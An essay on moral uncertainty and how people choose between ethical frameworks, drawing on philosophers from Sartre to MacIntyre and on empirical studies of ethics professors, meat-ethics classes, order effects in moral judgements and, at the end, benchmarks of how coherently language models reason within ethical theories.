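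Podgorski has a stronger argument, based on an imaginary case. An angel who knows what is good and never lies gives Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. From the squeal inside, she knows it contains one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. She divides her credence equally between two theories of value. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, these values are swapped.

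If only her uncertainty about the facts matters, she should decide by the expected value of opening the box on whichever theory is true. On both theories it is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −2) = −0.5, so she should leave it closed. But she trusts the angel, so she knows the box contains an azzip if Theory A is true and a buzzip if Theory B is true. Opening it is therefore certain to be worth 1. Tarsney considers this objection nearly decisive. It shows that ignoring moral credences can lead a person to reject an option she rightly knows to be better, though it doesn't refute Harman's claim about blame or show that people should always average.

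Hicks's *Non-Ideal Prescriptions for the Morally Uncertain* takes a middle position. It argues that moral requirements are objective but never exceed what a person can do by responding to reasons in the ways she currently can. A doctor may have a drug that would cure her patient but that, as far as she can tell, might kill him. To prescribe it, she would have to form a belief without evidence or stop caring about the risk, so she has no duty to prescribe it. Moral uncertainty limits people in a similar way, though they may still have to work on their limits. Someone who cannot yet bring herself to make peace with an enemy, for example, might have a duty to see a therapist. On this view, the student does nothing wrong merely by failing to act on a moral truth he cannot yet recognise, though he may have to keep looking for it.

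### Whether "what to do" is a question about ethics

These disputes have produced many meanings of "ought". Michael Zimmerman imagines a doctor, Jill, asking an adviser which drug to give her patient. Drug A would be best, Jill believes B would be, and her evidence favours C. The adviser tells her she objectively ought to give A, subjectively ought to give B, and ought to give C given her evidence. Jill complains that she wanted to know which "ought" to act on.

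Risberg (2023), in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, argues that no further fact could answer Jill's question of what to do. That people usually follow the subjective "ought" is only a fact about people. If someone tells her that one "ought" is the right one to follow, she can ask whether it is objectively or subjectively right. Risberg concludes that the question of what to do has no true answer. Jill settles it by forming an intention, which she would still have to do even if she knew every moral truth.

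Gibbard, by contrast, thinks that asking what one ought to do is the same as asking what to do, when "ought" takes everything into account. If a friend told us that she had worked out what she ought to do and had also worked out what to do, we would struggle to see the difference.

Risberg supports his view with a case from Matti Eklund, in which a community uses a word, "ought\*", just as we use "ought". Its members do what they judge they ought\* to do and resent people who don't, but the word applies to different acts. We ought to use our word, and they ought\* to use theirs, so we can't settle which to live by using either word. Risberg's account fits this case well, and on it the regress of rules could end when someone makes up her mind. But on his account Jill's intention, like Hare's decision of principle, cannot be the correct answer to her question, however carefully she forms it.

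### How one tradition can defeat another

MacIntyre accepts that there is no neutral standard but denies that every framework is therefore as good as any other. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argues that people always reason within some tradition, which supplies their standards of good argument. A tradition can fail by its own standards when its problems multiply and its usual methods no longer solve them. Its members may then learn a rival tradition from the inside, as they would a second first language. If the rival solves their problems and explains why their own tradition could not, MacIntyre thinks they must acknowledge that it is rationally superior.

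The Copernican revolution, which MacIntyre discussed in a 1977 essay, shows how this can happen. Greek and medieval astronomers held that the heavens move in circles at uniform speed. Yet planets sometimes seem to stop and go backwards. In the second century, Ptolemy explained this by placing each planet on a small circle whose centre travelled round a larger one. To fit the observations, he had to let the small circle's centre speed up and slow down, so its motion looked uniform only from a point to one side of the larger circle's centre. Later astronomers complained that this broke their own rule of uniform motion.

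In 1543, Copernicus published a system with the Sun near the middle and without Ptolemy's off-centre point. In his system, an outer planet seems to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it. He could also explain why Ptolemy's model for each planet contained a part that kept time with the Sun. That part accounted for the Earth's yearly motion. An astronomer trained on Ptolemy could therefore see why the old system had worked well and why it had needed awkward devices. He might still reasonably have rejected the new one in 1550, because nobody yet had a physics that could explain a moving Earth.

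MacIntyre's main ethical example is Thomas Aquinas, who knew both Augustine's Christianity and Aristotle's philosophy from the inside. On MacIntyre's reading, Aquinas used Augustine's idea of a corrupted will to explain wrongdoing that Aristotle could not, while keeping much of Aristotle's account of practical reasoning.

Ethical frameworks are harder to defeat in this way because they do not make predictions such as where a planet will be on a given night. They can still fail by their own standards, as Kant's does if it both forbids lying to a murderer and requires respect for the victim. Parfit's revision of Kant resembles the kind of argument MacIntyre has in mind, because it tried to explain where Kant went wrong. But Herman and Wood, who work within Kant's tradition, did not recognise their own problems in Parfit's account. MacIntyre also accepts that two traditions may coexist for a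 very long time without either defeating the other.

### How different ways of thinking can be

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Donald Davidson argued that nobody could have a way of thinking wholly different from ours. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands. If his eyesight is good, you will probably conclude that he uses the word "yawl" for ketches, not that he is wrong about the mast. Davidson thought that we always interpret people by assuming that most of their beliefs are true by our standards. If we could find no such agreement, we would have no reason to think they were speaking a language at all, and if we could find it, their way of thinking would not be wholly different from ours.

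Davidson later made a similar argument about values. If he is right, people with rival ethical frameworks always agree on a good deal and can argue from there. But they can agree on nearly everything else and still disagree about whether the doctor may kill the patient. MacIntyre objected that someone who knows two traditions well may understand ideas in one that she cannot translate into the other, so failing to translate an idea does not show that it makes no sense.

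Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, suggests that people may partly learn how to reason from their culture, as they learn a language, though he admits that the evidence is fragmentary. He then asks which way of reasoning we should use. Reflective equilibrium does not settle this, because a bad rule can agree with the inferences people accept. For example, many people believe that a seven becomes more likely each time the dice fail to show one, and they accept both this rule and the inferences that follow from it. Stich reports that some nineteenth-century logic textbooks endorsed versions of the rule.

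Stich's larger argument applies to any attempt to answer the question by analysing what we mean by "justified". A distant people might reason differently from us and also have a different notion of justified belief. Each group's reasoning would meet its own standard, so meeting that standard wouldn't help anyone choose between them. This is Cohen's worry about Oxford and Harvard on a larger scale.

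Some followers of Wittgenstein reply that justification has to end with our shared standards. Stich answers that we can judge those standards by other things we value, such as happiness, truth, or the power to predict and control nature. That works for the gambler, who will lose money if he bets on his rule. It works less well for ethics, because frameworks differ on how important happiness is compared with other values.

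### Which strategies survive

Of the ways an agent can relate to ethical frameworks, committing to one depends least on having a neutral way to judge between them. Sartre and Hare thought that reasons run out before they settle the choice, and someone who commits on this basis can admit that other people may reasonably choose differently.

Weighing and bargaining can be used only as methods that a person brings to the frameworks. Someone who averages must accept an exchange rate between frameworks and a rule that she cannot prove to every doubter. Bargaining avoids the exchange rate but needs a disagreement point. Tarsney's argument suggests that an agent can reasonably use either method, but a follower of Husserl's later ethics does not have to accept either as an impartial way to judge callings.

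A person seeking reflective equilibrium can still correct her views by standards she already accepts. She loses the assurance that someone who started from different views would have to agree with her, but Scanlon had already given that up. Pluralists are in much the same position, since they rely on judgements about particular cases. A synthesis faces a harder test because it has to persuade people on each side, by their own standards, that it has identified their mistakes. Parfit's synthesis has not yet done so.

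The lack of neutral ground seems to favour dissolution only if people need a standard that is neutral between all possible frameworks. Two people arguing usually need only a standard that is neutral between their two frameworks. The Mohist and the Confucian can both see that a neglected parent suffers, even if they disagree about who should help. Such shared ground can rule out some of the student's options, such as leaving to take revenge without telling his mother, but it may not be enough to choose between the rest.

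## Whether holding a framework changes what an agent does

If people behave much the same whatever framework they hold, choosing the wrong one matters less than it seems. Sartre's student wanted an answer because he expected to act on it. Philosophers and psychologists have tested how far people act on their moral views, mostly in smaller matters such as diet and charity. They have also tested whether moral judgements are stable enough for the strategies that rely on them.

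### What ethics professors think and do

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, asked professors in five American states for their opinions on everyday moral issues and then about their own habits. In early 2009 they sent the survey to 980 people and received 573 replies, from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They also sent the professors emails that seemed to come from students and counted how many they answered.

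| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Think a typical professor should give to charity | 91% | 76% | 75% |
| Average share of income given, among givers | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Rate giving blood as good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
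| Speak to their mother less than once a month | 11% | 12% | 5% |
| Test emails answered, out of three | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The ethicists held stricter views on several issues but did not behave noticeably better. On a combined score for seven kinds of behaviour, they averaged 4.4, the other philosophers 4.3 and the other professors 4.5. Diet was a partial exception, since 27% of the ethicists said they ate no mammal meat, compared with 20% of the other philosophers and 13% of the other professors.

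Much of this evidence is self-reported, and the self-reports were not always accurate. Researchers could check the claims of 122 professors who said they answered every student email, and only 31% of them had answered all three test messages. The ethicists' answers seemed about as honest as the other philosophers', so exaggeration probably does not hide a large difference between the two groups.

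The survey also asked the philosophers which theory they found most appealing. Virtue ethicists were the least likely to be organ donors and were more often neutral about organ and blood donation. Otherwise, Schwitzgebel and Rust found almost no differences between virtue ethicists, deontologists and consequentialists. Consequentialists were no more likely than the others to condemn eating meat, and no less likely to have eaten it the night before.

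This result suggests that choosing between the three theories is unlikely to transform someone's ordinary habits. But fewer than 60 of the respondents were consequentialists, so the survey could have missed modest differences. Finding a theory appealing is also a weaker commitment than trying to live by it. And the theories mostly agree about answering emails and giving blood, so the survey provides little evidence about a choice like the student's, where they may disagree. Similar conduct also doesn't support Parfit's claim that the theories converge, because people who accept incompatible theories may share the same habits.

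The comparison between theories left out the 31% of philosophers who had no settled position, so it cannot show whether people who stop looking for a correct framework behave any worse than people who have adopted one.

Schwitzgebel and Rust consider several explanations for the ethicists' ordinary behaviour. Philosophical reflection may have no effect on conduct, or it may improve some people while giving others excuses. Ethicists may also have started out worse than their colleagues and used philosophy to catch up. In the voting data, ethicists voted about as often as other professors, but the correlation between how highly they rated voting and how often they voted was stronger, at 0.36, compared with 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for non-philosophers. One simple explanation is that ethicists had adjusted their opinions to fit their habits. If so, a person who commits to a framework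 may partly be choosing a justification for how she already lives.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* quotes their conclusion that ethicists had stronger moral views but "did not differ in their moral behavior or attitude-behavior consistency". Diet was again an exception, as ethicists were more likely than their colleagues to be vegetarian. In *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, Hou, Ding and Yu (2022) ran the survey in mainland China and added questions about Confucian virtues. Only 368 of the 4,482 professors they contacted replied, so their sample may not represent Chinese professors well.

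### A class on eating meat

Students may be easier to influence than professors, who have had decades to settle into their habits. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. In one week of term, about half the discussion groups read and spent fifty minutes discussing an essay by James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. These students could also watch a film promoting vegetarianism. The other groups read and discussed an essay by Singer about giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer predicted that the first group would buy less meat afterwards, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable difference.

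Schwitzgebel turned out to be wrong. The study included 1,143 students, and the researchers obtained campus food receipts for 495 of them. Among students who had discussed meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%. Among those who had discussed charity, it stayed at 52%. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Judging by the receipts, only one student became vegetarian, so most of the change came from many students eating slightly less meat.

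The experiment had some weaknesses. The researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random, and every teaching assistant who led a discussion of meat was a vegetarian. The researchers also gave students vouchers for a campus restaurant, but only a third of the students used them, and just 10% of voucher users in each group bought a meal without meat.

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second experiment that dealt with some of these problems. In it, 730 students read Rachels's essay, about half of them saw the film, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The researchers had receipts for 113 of these students and for 226 others who had not taken the courses. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases among the students who took the courses and stayed at about 30% among the others. The drop was similar whether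 or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian. It was larger among students who saw the film (from 30% to 21%) than among those who did not (from 30% to 25%), and the drop among those who did not see it was only just statistically significant. With so few receipts, the study had only about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first experiment.

The change may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante with 215 economics students at Occidental College. After a talk on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it, the share of the students' lunches and dinners that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, but it was back to roughly its old level by the end of the year.

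It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the argument. In the first Riverside experiment, students' opinions about factory-farmed meat correlated only weakly (−0.13) with how much meat they bought. Some students may have bought less meat out of disgust, or because they were copying classmates they admired. A good argument can also fail to persuade, or even backfire. Students who had read Singer's case against spending money on luxuries were less inclined to avoid luxuries than students who had read about meat.

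These experiments show that a short discussion can change what some people do, but the researchers did not ask anyone to adopt a framework. A Kantian, a utilitarian and a virtue ethicist could all accept Rachels's argument. So a person who wants her ethics to affect her life might do better to examine one habit at a time than to settle on a theory first. The experiments did not test the years of practice that Aristotle and the Buddhists recommended.

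### The order in which people consider cases

Reflective equilibrium starts from considered judgements about cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether philosophers' judgements depend on the order in which they read the cases, which should not matter. They compared professional philosophers with two other groups, using pairs of cases such as trolley and footbridge.

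People who read about the footbridge first tended to condemn both pushing the man and diverting the trolley. People who read about the trolley first often approved of diverting it but still condemned pushing the man. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected which general principles they later accepted, including the doctrine of double effect, according to which causing a harm can be permissible as a side effect of doing good, but not as the means to it. The doctrine appeals to someone who has just judged the two cases differently, because it explains the difference.

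The effect on principles was less consistent than the effect on cases. *Ethicists' Judgments*, an earlier draft of a follow-up paper, reports that the 2012 study found the opposite pattern among non-philosophers. The order in which philosophers saw some unrelated cases about moral luck also affected whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect. The draft describes the evidence on principles as tentative and the effects as highly dependent on context.

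In the follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) again found that the order of the cases affected philosophers' judgements at least as much as those of academics in other fields. The same was true of whether identical outcomes were described as lives saved or as deaths. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think of other ways to describe the case did not reduce either effect.

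Some philosophers had hoped that training would protect them from such influences. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the "expertise defense". Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists and laypeople for five common biases. The ethicists also showed some of these biases, though they did slightly better than laypeople in some cases.

Anyone seeking reflective equilibrium has reason to worry about this. If the student had thought about the doctor in the epidemic before the woman with the disabled brother, he might have judged her differently and ended up with a different principle. He can check by going through the cases again in a different order, and then put less trust in any judgement that changes. Pluralists need the same check, since they rely on judgement to decide which duty matters most.

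The examples someone meets first may also affect what she does if she weighs or bargains between theories, because her credences may depend partly on them. My Favourite Theory is especially sensitive to this. If her credence in a theory slips from 0.51 to 0.49, she may have to switch from one extreme option to another. Such a small shift can also change what averaging recommends, but only between options that were already close in expected choiceworthiness.

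### Balancing values without a theory

Most people have never chosen an ethical theory, and critics of pluralism suspect that without one they must weigh values arbitrarily. Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues tested this in a 2022 study in *PNAS*. They described a war in which bombing civilians would bring an earlier surrender and save conscripted soldiers. Participants could recommend no bombing, enough to end the war at once, or anything in between. The researchers varied how many soldiers each civilian death would save, and asked for a judgement in 21 versions of the case.

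Someone who only wanted to minimise deaths would choose an extreme whenever one saved the most lives, and someone with an absolute rule against killing civilians would never bomb. Many participants chose a compromise, and adjusted it when saving lives required more or fewer deaths. Their answers also largely passed a standard economic test of consistency. A person fails this test if, for example, she ranks one result above another in one version and reverses that ranking in a different version where both are available.

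The study is good evidence that people can balance two values in an orderly way without applying a single principle. This answers part of the charge that pluralists choose arbitrarily, but a person can be consistent and still care too little about civilians. The result also fits monism, because someone following one complex theory they couldn't state would also give consistent answers. The participants judged an imaginary war, so the study does not show that they would act on their judgements.

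### Language models asked to follow a framework

Researchers can tell a language model which framework to use, or describe one case to it in several ways, and compare the results. *MOREBENCH* (2025) uses the first method. Experts in moral philosophy listed the points that good reasoning should include for 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories. Another model then used these lists to check the reasoning of 14 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

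The models averaged 65.9 out of 100 on Kantian ethics and 64.8 on Bentham's utilitarianism. They averaged lower on Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0) and on David Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7), which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. Scores varied more between models than between theories. On virtue ethics, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 and the largest Qwen3 model scored 74.7. A system that weighed several theories would therefore represent some of them better than others, however much credence it gave each one. The scores measure how well a model reasons within a theory, so they can't be used to tell whether it would act on its conclusions.

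Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models apply one ethical stance coherently when the wording changes. They used three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each of four scenarios, they wrote nine prompts, three each in the style of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They translated the answers into formal logic and looked for conflicts between pairs of answers that shared a scenario and stance.

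They found conflicts in nine of 36 pairs for deontology. Their results for individual models imply seven of 36 for utilitarianism and three of 36 for virtue ethics, slightly below their reported averages. The highest rate, 78%, comes from a single deontological scenario about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband.

That figure probably overstates the incoherence. One prompt in the scenario asked whether it was right to lie to her, breaking the duty of truthfulness. Another asked whether it was right to tell her the truth, putting a rule before the duty to protect her. These prompts concern opposite acts and different duties, so they differ in more than wording. Nokhiz and colleagues also counted two of Llama's answers as conflicting because in one the right choice depended on motives and consequences, and in the other on weighing honesty against harm, though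 a person could consistently say both.
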